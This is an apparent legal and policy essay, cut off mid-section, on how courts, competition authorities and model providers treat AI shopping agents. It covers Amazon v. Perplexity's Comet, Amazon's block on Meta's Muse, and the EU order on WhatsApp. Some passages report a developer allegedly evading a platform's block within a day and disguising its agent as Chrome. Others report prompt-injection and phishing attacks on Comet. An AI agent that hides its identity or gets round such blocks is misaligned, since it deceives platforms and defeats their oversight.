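Perplexity refused to comply. Amazon then introduced a technical measure to block the assistant, and within 24 hours, according to Kaba, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it. Kaba also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity built Comet on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and some other Chromium browsers also identify themselves as Chrome, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of disguise. If Amazon has the timing right, the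 release within a day of the block is much stronger evidence that Perplexity deliberately evaded it.

Amazon raised the matter again in September without success. Kaba's letter of 31 October gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. on 3 November to comply. On 4 November, Amazon sued in federal court in California under the CFAA and its state counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that Perplexity's trespass was no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick".

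On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit had required a company acting for account holders to have permission from both the account holders and the platform. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that, in her view, a customer's consent to the assistant did not amount to consent from Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" of violations, barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems or opening accounts for that purpose, and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. McCarthy called her decision a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents.

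The injunction was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit suspended it before then (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). It therefore never kept Comet out of Amazon's store.

### Why the Ninth Circuit reversed

According to a Reuters report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung thought at the June hearing that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. One possibility, he said, was that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. John Hinderaker, a trial judge from Arizona sitting on the panel, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" He found the case difficult because Congress had not written the 1986 law with AI in mind.

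The judges decided the case on 4 August without answering him. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. They read "access" as entering the computer system and "whoever" as a person, which in law includes a company. The assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the judges had to identify who had used it to enter Amazon's computers. They concluded that it was the customer, because the customer's browser sent the requests. EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief explaining how Comet works, notes that the court called its description the clearest.

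Perplexity had reached the same result by comparing Comet with an ordinary browser. In a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, it argued that when a person visits Amazon in Safari, Apple has not accessed Amazon merely because it makes Safari. Amazon argued that the customers were intermediaries between Perplexity and the store, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. Amazon had a point, since Apple does not receive a picture of each page and work out which button Safari should press next. The judges accepted that Perplexity's servers did both for Comet, but still thought it decisive that those servers never contacted Amazon's.

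The appeal judges also used that fact to distinguish *Power Ventures*, where Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 trial-court decision, helped Perplexity more. BrandTotal's browser extension had passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, and the judge declined to treat this as access to Meta's servers. Comet's assistant is more active, since it clicks and types, but the appeal judges thought the two products were alike in the respect that mattered, because neither involved the company's servers communicating directly with the platform's.

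Kaba's letter had cited the same decision on the question of loss. A company suing under the CFAA must show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, and the *BrandTotal* judge had allowed a platform to count what it spent investigating an intruder. That does not help Amazon unless it can first show access.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. They feared that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could expose people to prosecution for using an AI browser. This worry is a little inconsistent with their own holding, because if the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, the customer is also the one who might break the statute. Goldman, in his comments on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against users. Amazon would probably lose most of those claims, because customers have permission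 to enter their own accounts and *Power Ventures* itself held that breaking a site's terms is not enough to violate the CFAA.

The ruling on California's CDAFA is harder to follow. McCarthy notes that the state law is broader, and the judges wrote that it concerns "the person accessing or causing the access". Perplexity's instructions determine which pages the browser requests next, so Perplexity could well count as causing the access. The judges still reached the same result as under the CFAA.

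A preliminary injunction also requires evidence of irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later payment cannot make up for. Amazon said that the assistant might not choose the best price or product for the customer. The judges considered this comparatively weak and abstract, and Amazon's security evidence did not convince them either. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

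WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) says the decision was the first from a federal appeals court on agents and the CFAA. The judges assessed only what Amazon was likely to prove on the evidence so far, and they left open claims in tort and contract. They also indicated that a company with more control over its agent, or one whose servers contacted a site directly, might itself count as having accessed the site. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless". The court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

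### What the footnote means for customers

The judges preserved, in a footnote, Amazon's power to regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". Together with the holding, this makes the customer who accepted those terms responsible for both the access and any breach, even though Perplexity designs the assistant, decides what goes in the user-agent string and chooses whether to work around a block.

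Amazon has little reason to pursue a customer who breaks its terms by using a shopping agent to buy something, because Amazon still makes the sale.

The ruling also affects how developers build agents. Cooley advises them that agents carry more legal risk if they do not use the customer's computer as a relay. Following that advice changes who the law regards as the visitor, but it need not make the agent safer or more honest. A customer who installs a browser to save time on shopping is unlikely to know that she has legally become the visitor.

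### The amended complaint

On 21 September 2026 Amazon tried to shift responsibility back to Perplexity by filing an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit by telling it "something its own servers contradicted", in Constantin's words. The appeal had depended on one point, that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. If Amazon disputes this and can prove otherwise, Perplexity loses its main distinction from Power Ventures. Amazon could then revive its anti-hacking claims, because the appeal judges ruled on a preliminary record.

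Contract law lets Amazon avoid the argument over who accessed its computers, but Amazon must still connect Perplexity to a contract. Buy with Pro may help, because somebody at Perplexity presumably accepted Amazon's terms to run the accounts it managed in 2024, and a company account tied hiQ to LinkedIn's user agreement. But Comet works through customers' accounts, so Perplexity could ask for a narrow reading of Amazon's terms. Meta lost to Bright Data because the judge read Meta's terms as covering only what Bright Data did while logged in to its own accounts.

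In November 2024, Perplexity promised to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the companies had a deal. That promise might itself be a contract, but Amazon would have to prove its exact terms and what Perplexity got in return.

Amazon could also argue that Perplexity induced customers to break the Conditions of Use, and it has better evidence than most platforms would. Perplexity's executives knew about the Agent Terms by August 2025, and customers cannot comply with those terms while Comet conceals the assistant, so Perplexity's design causes the breach. In X's suit against Bright Data, a trial judge let a comparable claim about scraping tools go forward, but the companies moved to settle before X had proved it.

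Claiming damages would be awkward for Amazon. It can include the cost of tracing and blocking Comet, but it may have lost more from advertisements that customers never saw. FindLaw notes that Perplexity has accused Amazon of caring more about advertising than security, which Amazon disputes. A claim for lost advertising revenue would weaken that denial.

As of late September 2026, the district court had not ruled on the amended complaint. No court order barred Comet from Amazon's store, though Amazon remained free to block Comet if it could recognise it.

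### The block on Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, two days before the Ninth Circuit ruled against Amazon for the second time. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as a personal agent for everyone that can book travel, fill in forms, negotiate and buy things. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) also reported. A virtual machine is a self-contained computer that exists in software on a larger one. The one Muse uses has a browser and stores the user's data and logins. A separate agent called Sentinel checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet, and Muse asks the user before buying anything.

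Amazon says Meta never told it that Muse would use the store. It asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began to block the agent on the evening of Sunday 20 September, as Bishop (2026) first reported that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a pop-up in which Amazon told them that continued access by an unauthorised AI agent violated its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

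The Ninth Circuit's footnote had left this approach open. Amazon addressed the customer and cited the customer's contract, but it stopped Muse with a technical block, without going to court. The pop-up also gives Amazon evidence. A customer who has seen it and sends Muse back can hardly claim not to know the rule, and Meta would struggle to deny knowing what Amazon's customers had promised. Amazon blocked Muse twelve days after it launched. By then, Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity had run for more than ten months without producing an order that took effect.

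Amazon's spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that outside applications that buy things for customers should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. According to reports Constantin collected from several outlets, Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and scrapes account data. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalisation of its pages, so customers see products chosen without regard to their shopping history.

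Meta did not respond to reporters' questions about the block. Its launch statement says that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because these go into secure storage and the agent can use them without seeing them. This is a narrower point than the one Amazon raised, since by Meta's own description a machine in Meta's cloud stores the passwords, even if the AI model never sees them. Meta also promised a later version, Muse Confidential VM, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta could access the contents of the present version. The launch statement does not address whether Muse should identify itself to shops, or whether a shop may refuse it.

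Muse is more exposed legally than Comet because the browser that contacts Amazon runs on Meta's computers, and Amazon has told Meta to keep it out, much as Facebook told Power. The appeal judges expressly left room for a different result on facts like these. Meta's best reply may be that each virtual machine is in effect the customer's own computer, which Meta only hosts. Goldman mentions a useful precedent, the *Cablevision* case, in which a company recorded television programmes for customers on remote equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Meta's argument would be stronger if users alone held the key to their virtual machines, as Meta plans.

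Muse may also be easier to block because its requests come from a data centre, which a platform can usually recognise, whereas Comet's come from customers' own machines. As of late September, Amazon was still blocking Muse.

### The policy for sellers' agents

Amazon has more power over the merchants who sell on its site. On 4 March 2026 it added an Agent Policy to its Business Solutions Agreement, the contract that sellers sign. Amazon announced that sellers' AI agents must identify themselves as automated, comply with the policy and stop when asked. These duties are similar to those for shoppers' agents. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* notes that Amazon specified no threshold or process for restricting an agent's access.

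The same kind of rule is likely to work better with merchants. A shopper who loses an Amazon account can buy elsewhere, but a merchant who loses one may lose most of its income. Merchants therefore have good reason to press their software suppliers to follow the policy, or to switch to one that does. This gives developers a reason to comply even if they have signed nothing with Amazon, because their paying customers demand it. Merchants' dependence on Amazon also leaves them exposed if it uses its discretion badly.

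### Security, advertising and the choice of an agent

A Perplexity spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2026) that people "have the right to choose their own AI". On this view, since account holders may look at their own orders and spend their own money, it should not matter whether they do so by hand or through software they trust. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle a competitor, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

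Amazon has a large advertising business to protect, which brought in $68 billion in 2025, about 10 per cent of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Sponsored listings are worth much less if software reads the page. The analyst Eric Seufert, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*, thinks retailers block agents to control the customer relationship and earn advertising money from their own data. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had also moved against automated visitors from Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the one that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information.

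Amazon also has its own shopping assistants. It told Judge Chesney that its shopping bot differs from Perplexity's, according to Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the major difference between Comet and Amazon's assistant Help Me Decide is that Amazon's still requires a person to look at the website. If so, that difference protects Amazon's advertising.

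Amazon's security complaint may be valid even if the company also has a commercial motive. An agent inside a logged-in account can see past orders and use stored payment details. It may also be open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Kaba's letter cites published research on an attack called CometJacking, in which one click could make Comet's assistant steal data. Other testers found that Comet would open an obvious phishing email, visit the fraudulent site and ask its user for bank login details. Kaba adds that Perplexity's terms give the company broad rights to collect passwords and shopping histories but disclaim responsibility for data security.

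These reports show real flaws in Comet as it was in 2025, but not that anyone robbed an Amazon customer through it, which may be why the appeal judges were not persuaded. Still, if Amazon cannot tell an agent's session from the customer's, it cannot apply extra checks to the agent or suspend it when researchers publish a new attack. That is a strong argument for making agents identify themselves. Perplexity's argument about user choice does not answer it, because a customer can choose her own assistant and still have it identify itself.

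The same argument gives much less support to Amazon's claim that it may turn away an agent that does identify itself. Amazon bases that claim on a business's freedom to choose its sales channels, and Hendrickson's comparison with delivery apps has some force. A restaurant that dislikes an app's fees or the cold food it delivers can ask to be removed. But a delivery app usually takes the order on its own site and stands between the restaurant and the diner. A Comet user buys from Amazon through her own account, so Amazon keeps the sale and her purchase history but loses the chance to show her other products before checkout. The assistant may overlook a cheaper kettle, but that risk is mostly hers to take.

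The Knight First Amendment Institute told the Ninth Circuit that journalists and researchers study platforms with tools that volunteers allow into their accounts. If a platform could make such tools illegal by objecting to them, it could shut down investigations of itself. This is a good reason to keep anti-hacking law out of the dispute. This argument bears less on whether Amazon may block a shopping agent by technical means, as it did with Muse. A legal right for users to send an agent would restrict such blocking, but it could still let Amazon require agents to disclose whose they are.

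## Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

Eleven months before Amazon blocked Muse, Meta moved to shut other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp by rewriting the contract for the app's business interface. That contract gave Meta far more control over developers than Amazon has over Perplexity. Competition authorities in Italy, Brazil and the European Union then overrode the new terms.

### The business interface and its new terms

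The WhatsApp for Business API lets a company connect its own systems to WhatsApp, for example to tell customers that an order has shipped. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, and AI companies later used it to offer assistants that users could add as contacts and chat with. In *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) recounts that the Spanish assistant Luzia arrived in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta did not charge for the assistants' replies to users' questions.

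At least one of these services was a full agent. Poke, from the Californian start-up The Interaction Company, connects to a user's email, calendar and files, and can reschedule a meeting or book a trip in response to a short text message.

On 15 October 2025 Meta added a section on "AI Providers" to the WhatsApp Business Solution Terms, which govern use of WhatsApp's business API. The section, quoted in a decision by the Italian competition authority (AGCM, 2025), barred developers of large language models, general-purpose assistants "or similar technologies" from accessing or using the API to offer that technology when it is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality". A restaurant, for example, could still use AI to take orders. Meta kept the right to decide "in its sole discretion" what counted as similar or primary. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and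 from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available.

This clause does much better than eBay's on reach, detection and enforcement. A developer needs a business account to use the API, so it has agreed to the terms it would be breaking. Meta knows which company holds each account and can switch the account off. OpenAI offered to help pay for running the infrastructure, and Luzia's developer, Factoria Elcano, asked Meta to exempt at least some kinds of message, but Meta told AGCM that it would make no exceptions.

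### From a ban to a fee to free access

AGCM had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp, where users saw its icon on the main screen but had to add any rival as a contact. In November it widened the case to cover the new terms. On 24 December it announced an interim order requiring Meta to suspend the terms immediately while the investigation continued. AGCM's *A576* (2025) explains that the ban might seriously and irreparably harm competition before the investigation ended. The order covered only effects in Italy. Brazil's competition authority suspended the policy there in January 2026, with a daily fine of R$250,000, according to PPC Land (2026).

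The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, opened an investigation on 4 December 2025 and at first left Italy to AGCM. On 9 February 2026 it sent Meta a statement of objections, the document setting out its case, and warned that it might impose an interim order. Meta replied on 2 March and two days later replaced the ban with a fee for each message an assistant sent. On 15 April the Commission sent further objections about the fee and extended its case to Italy. After a hearing on 5 May, Meta offered a month of free access, starting on 13 May, while the two sides discussed a settlement.

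They did not reach one, and on 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to readmit general-purpose assistants within five working days, on the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025. The order lasts until the Commission decides the whole case, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, it could face a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover, and daily payments of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover until it complies, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). Based on Meta's 2024 turnover of €152 billion, the fine could reach about €15 billion and the daily payments about €21 million. In the American scraping cases, no scraper faced penalties of that size for breaking a platform's terms.

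Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm acting for it. The Commission published the full text of its decision on 20 October.

### The Commission's test

For an interim order the Commission needs only a case "at first sight", together with urgency. It made three findings.

The Commission found that Meta had probably dominated the European market for consumer messaging apps since at least January 2023. According to the law firm Steptoe, the finding rests on WhatsApp's large user base and on network effects, meaning that people stay on WhatsApp because the people they want to message are there. Dominance matters because EU competition law, in Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits only the abuse of a dominant position, so a company without one may generally choose its business partners.

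The Commission also found that Meta had probably abused its dominant position by refusing access to infrastructure it had developed for other companies and had already opened to them. This is the most contested part of the decision. Under a 1998 judgment, *Bronner*, a dominant company has to give a rival access to its infrastructure only if, among other conditions, the rival can't do without it. The EU's Court of Justice made an exception in February 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to let another company's app run on Android Auto, its software for cars. A rival no longer has to show that access is indispensable if the company built the platform for others to use. Schrepel found that the WhatsApp decision was the first in which the Commission had applied this exception. The Commission used Meta's earlier grant of access to decide which test applied, whereas in previous cases about withdrawn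 access, it and the courts had weighed such history within the older test.

The last finding was urgency. Teresa Ribera (2026), the commissioner in charge of competition, argued in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the market for assistants could tip towards Meta before an ordinary investigation ended, and that a later ruling could not undo this. She listed ChatGPT and small services such as Luzia and Poke among those that users had been able to reach through WhatsApp.

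The order may not survive the appeal. Steptoe notes that when the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, the court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted the legal reasoning, and the Commission eventually withdrew them. Steptoe also expects the main case to depend on whether assistants need the WhatsApp API or just find it useful. The Commission disagrees, writing in its full text that access "does not need to be indispensable". If the judges side with Steptoe, Meta's position will be considerably stronger.

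### Meta's defences

Meta first defended the ban on technical grounds. Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025) quotes a spokesperson saying that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support". This is plausible, because Meta designed the interface for companies talking to their customers, and people may send an assistant far more messages than they send an airline. But Meta turned down OpenAI's offer to share the cost, and by March it was willing to carry the same traffic for a fee. Ribera also said the order required no new engineering, only a return to what Meta had been doing until January. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission did not accept that technical pressure justified the exclusion.

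Meta also argued that assistants did not need WhatsApp. Its best evidence is ChatGPT, which launched in 2022 and became the most widely used chatbot, although it did not join WhatsApp until December 2024. Luzia has had its own app since January 2024 and also runs on Telegram. The Commission rejected this argument too. It read the Android Auto judgment as requiring it to show only that losing WhatsApp could shut rivals out, not that they had no other way to reach users. Losing WhatsApp seems more likely to shut out Poke, which works inside messaging apps, than ChatGPT.

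Meta's third argument is that rivals would be free-riding. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), it complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for nothing, and called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". This is the hardest of Meta's arguments to dismiss, because a company that starts with a price of zero is ordinarily allowed to raise it later, and Schrepel found no earlier Commission order under Article 102 that had fixed the price of access at zero. The Commission answers that Meta had already made its investment decision by choosing to let assistants in and not charging for their replies. That reasoning supports a temporary return to the old terms more strongly than permanent free access.

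### Why a fee counted as a ban

The fee Meta introduced on 4 March ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the recipient's country. This is trivial for a shop that sends a customer two messages about a parcel, but an assistant may reply dozens of times in one conversation. A user who gets ten replies a day would cost the developer about €15 to €40 a month in fees alone, and ChatGPT and many of its competitors have free versions. Meta AI did not have to pay the fee. Ribera said the charge was "not economically sustainable" for Meta's competitors, and the Commission treated it as equivalent to refusing access.

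If the Commission had prohibited the ban but allowed any price, Meta could have kept its rivals out by charging a high fee. The Commission prevented this by judging the fee by its effect, but neither Meta nor its rivals can tell from the decision how much Meta could lawfully charge. Some fee would presumably be low enough for rival assistants to afford and high enough to answer Meta's complaint about free-riding.

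### How far the case reaches

The order limits the terms that one dominant company may set in Europe. It doesn't apply to a small marketplace that bans agents, and eBay's clause would raise the same issue only if eBay dominated a European market. Meta keeps most of its contract. Assistants that return to WhatsApp must still follow the business terms that applied before October 2025, and Meta can act against any that send spam.

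The reasoning also puts a company that has opened an interface in a worse position than one that never did. A dominant messaging service that had kept assistants out from the start could insist that their developers prove they can't do without access. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to open an interface, or to charge for access from the first day.

Europe also has the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes fixed duties on the largest platforms, including WhatsApp. Steptoe explains that none of those duties fitted this case. For instance, the DMA requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services, but not to admit AI assistants to its business interface. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *AI Assistants* notes that the Commission has applied the DMA to assistants elsewhere, in a July 2026 decision on how Google must let them work with its Android operating system.

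American antitrust law is much less helpful to excluded developers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that even a monopolist has no general duty to help its competitors. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains stopped selling a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth after years of profitable sales. OpenAI could argue that Meta also ended an arrangement it had entered freely. But the Court in *Trinko* placed *Aspen* close to the outer limit of liability, and Meta could reply that it gained nothing from carrying rivals' messages for free. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) want agents to have more access, but they too consider ordinary antitrust law unpromising.

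### A general right to act through an agent

Competition orders also don't address the shopper who wants to send an agent into her own account at a store. The WhatsApp case concerned developers that wanted to offer a service through an interface built for businesses. The shopper's claim to access does not obviously depend on whether the store is dominant. Pattison and colleagues, a group of philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, propose three principles for her situation.

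They call the central one delegation. A user entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent, and there should be a strong presumption against blocking that agent. The agent needs no entitlement of its own because it exercises the user's. They compare it to a browser, which a site should not choose for its users, and to a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot. The agent must stay within what the user authorised. If it also collects training data for its developer, it exceeds the delegation and loses the protection.

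One objection is that many services forbid customers to share an account with another person. Pattison and colleagues reply that the other person gets something he would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas an AI agent would never have been a customer. This is less true of the agent's developer, since Perplexity earns money and goodwill from what Comet does in Amazon's store and may one day send those shoppers elsewhere. Browser makers profit too, so the analogy with a browser still holds, but the claim that only the user benefits does not.

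Their next principle, transparency, applies to both platforms and agents. Platforms should disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why. Agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. Where a person could have visited anonymously, the agent need only show that someone has authorised it, without saying who. Amazon's rule that agents must identify themselves would satisfy half of this principle, but Amazon would also have to publish its reasons for blocking an agent.

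The last principle, proportional restriction, governs those grounds. A platform may restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, and the restriction must be the mildest measure that works and do more good than harm. Evidence of the risk can come from real incidents or safety tests. Server load, fraud, threats to other people's privacy and unlawful purchases all count as such risks. In exceptional cases, a support group may also keep its forum for humans. A platform may not restrict agents to protect its own agent from competition. Pattison and colleagues suspect that protecting advertising revenue is not a valid reason either, because the law lets people use ad blockers.

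This standard leads to much the same result for WhatsApp as the Commission's, but without any finding of dominance. The strain on Meta's servers would be a legitimate concern, but a total ban would fail the standard because Meta had milder measures available, such as a limit on messages or the cost-sharing that OpenAI offered. A fee tied to the real cost of the traffic would probably meet the standard.

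None of this is law. Pattison and colleagues think the FTC could already treat secret blocking as a deceptive practice if a platform sells subscriptions without disclosing that it degrades customers' agents. They look to legislation for the rest, and think disclosure and common identification standards are the most likely parts to pass. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act, which they describe as very close to their own work.

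*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Zefang Wu, 2026), a commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's Digest, proposes a narrower change concerning the CFAA. In Perplexity's case, the Ninth Circuit's test was whose computer sent the requests. Wu considers this a poor test for the long term, since developers increasingly run agents on their own servers, and would ask instead whom the agent was acting for. Wu argues that courts should presume that an agent carrying out its user's task shares the user's permission to access the platform, wherever the agent's software runs. The platform could defeat the presumption by showing that the developer had used a particular session for its own ends, for instance by using the user's login to gain access for its own commercial project.

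Wu takes the idea from agency law, under which an employer is liable for what an employee does on the job but not for what the employee does purely on his own business. The idea also has some precedent in computer law. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company used automated tools to download files for Oracle's customers, in breach of Oracle's terms. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate California's computer access statute, because the customers were entitled to the files and Oracle's terms prohibited only the method.

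The presumption would protect developers only from hacking claims. Wu expressly leaves platforms free to close accounts, sue for breach of contract and block agents by technical means. The presumption would therefore not affect Amazon's block on Muse, whereas the delegation principle would require Amazon to justify it.

Wu's proposal is weak on disguised agents. Wu would not hold it against Perplexity that Comet allegedly posed as an ordinary browser, because it did so to finish users' errands. Yet the platform has to prove that a developer strayed from the errand, and Wu expects it to start with the requests that reach its servers. Those requests are of little use as evidence if the platform can't tell an agent's from a customer's. The presumption would be fairer to platforms if a developer that hid its agent's identity lost its benefit.

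### What platforms can say against such a right

Platforms object first that they own the servers. Amazon pays for its store, and *Trinko* supports its freedom to decide whom to serve. Pattison and colleagues answer that they want to change the law, not apply the existing one, and that the law already protects screen readers and ad blockers, which also come between a site and its visitor. They add that platforms claim to be neutral venues when someone tries to hold them liable for users' conduct. These are good replies to a claim of absolute control, but they are less persuasive against a shop that just wants to sell in its own way. The principles also contain no exemption for small sites, and a hobby forum, unlike a dominant platform, can't afford lawyers to show that each restriction is proportionate.

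Cost is a more practical objection. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times the traffic of a person. If agents also skip the advertisements, a site pays more to serve each visit and earns less from it. The principles allow restrictions based on cost, and the paper suggests replacing advertising with licensing deals and small automatic payments, though it concedes that it has no complete economic plan. Until such payments are common, a site that depends on advertising would lose money while users and developers benefited.

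Platforms also fear that scrapers would exploit a right for users' agents. According to the internet company Cloudflare, bots collecting training data produced as much as 32 times the traffic of user-directed agents at the peak in 2025. Pattison and colleagues would let platforms block any bot that fails to identify itself and its user, which deals with anonymous scrapers. An agent that truthfully identifies itself and makes a purchase for its user, but also keeps a copy of every page for its developer, is harder to catch because the platform receives the same requests whether or not the developer keeps the copies.

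## What model providers' own terms forbid, and how they are enforced

Meta could shut an assistant out of WhatsApp because the assistant's developer had an account there. The company that supplies an agent's model has a similar but broader power. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google withdraws a developer's access to its model, every copy of the developer's agent has to switch models or stop, whereas Amazon can stop an agent only at Amazon. The providers' terms are therefore an obvious place for rules about how agents treat outsiders.

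### Rules for agents on other companies' services

Two of the three providers revised their rules in November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas. It applies to everyone who submits inputs to the company's model, Claude, including the customers of developers that build on it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November, a week after the company updated the separate *Service terms* (2026) that cover its agents. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not mention agents.

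In January 2025, by contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. It released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence a few paragraphs long. The main condition is that anyone who passes on copies must keep the copyright notice.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek-R1 licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
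| Acting on others' services | No breaching or damaging others' systems | No unauthorised access, no extra accounts to get round safeguards | No abuse of or interference with others' services | No rule |
| Other sites' terms | Users told that they may apply | No circumventing them | Not mentioned in the policy | No rule |
| Disclosing AI | No passing off output as human | Consumer-facing agents must disclose that they are AI | No claiming sole human authorship in order to deceive | No rule |
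| Training on outputs | Not for competing models | Not for any model without permission | Not for competing models | Allowed |

Only Anthropic requires respect for other sites' terms. Its policy forbids behaviour that circumvents "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". A developer would probably breach this rule if it ran its agent on Claude and released a workaround within a day of a platform's block, as Amazon alleges Perplexity did. It is less clear whether a user breaks the rule just by sending an agent to a shop that bans agents. "Circumvent" suggests evading a term rather than ignoring it, and the rule appears in a list of fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices. On the strictest reading, the policy would cover every site's terms, including the undefined words in eBay's clause.

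Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also gives examples of forbidden conduct, such as creating or managing several accounts to get around a platform's safeguards. That would cover an agent that opens a second account to exceed a ticket limit.

OpenAI tells users that third-party terms may apply to an agent's purchases, but its usage policies do not require anyone to follow those terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit using its services in a way that violates anyone's rights, and a shop could argue that this includes its rights under a contract. OpenAI is stricter about high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, credit and insurance, which no one may automate without human review. Under that rule, an agent could negotiate the price of a camera on its own, but a person should review a lease before the agent commits to it.

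On disclosure, OpenAI and Google prohibit certain lies, while Anthropic requires consumer-facing agents that communicate directly with "external users" to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. They need not name Claude or Anthropic. If a buyer's agent messages a person selling a camera, this rule protects her only if she counts as an external user of that agent. Anthropic separately forbids fake personas that convince people they are dealing with a human, so the agent may not pose as a human to her. If the seller's own agent answers the messages, there may be no person to mislead, and neither Anthropic rule clearly requires the buyer's agent to identify itself to the seller's agent.

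None of the three usage policies has a rule written for dealings with another developer's agent, though a few provisions come close. Businesses can set up their own agents inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI advises users to use only those they "know and trust". OpenAI's terms for outside developers prohibit apps that threaten users' security and let OpenAI remove apps from ChatGPT at any time and for any reason. Those terms give OpenAI a contract with the outside developer, whereas the two developers in the camera sale had no contract with each other, but the protection applies only within ChatGPT.

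Anthropic's policy prohibits prompt injection against its own products. It also forbids planting misleading material in the sources from which "AI systems draw answers", which protects other companies' systems too. Neither provision clearly covers an agent that hides an instruction in a message to a counterparty's agent running on a rival's model. The general bans on fraud and on circumventing other services' guardrails probably do, but Anthropic can enforce them only if it finds out about the violation.

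### From account to suspension

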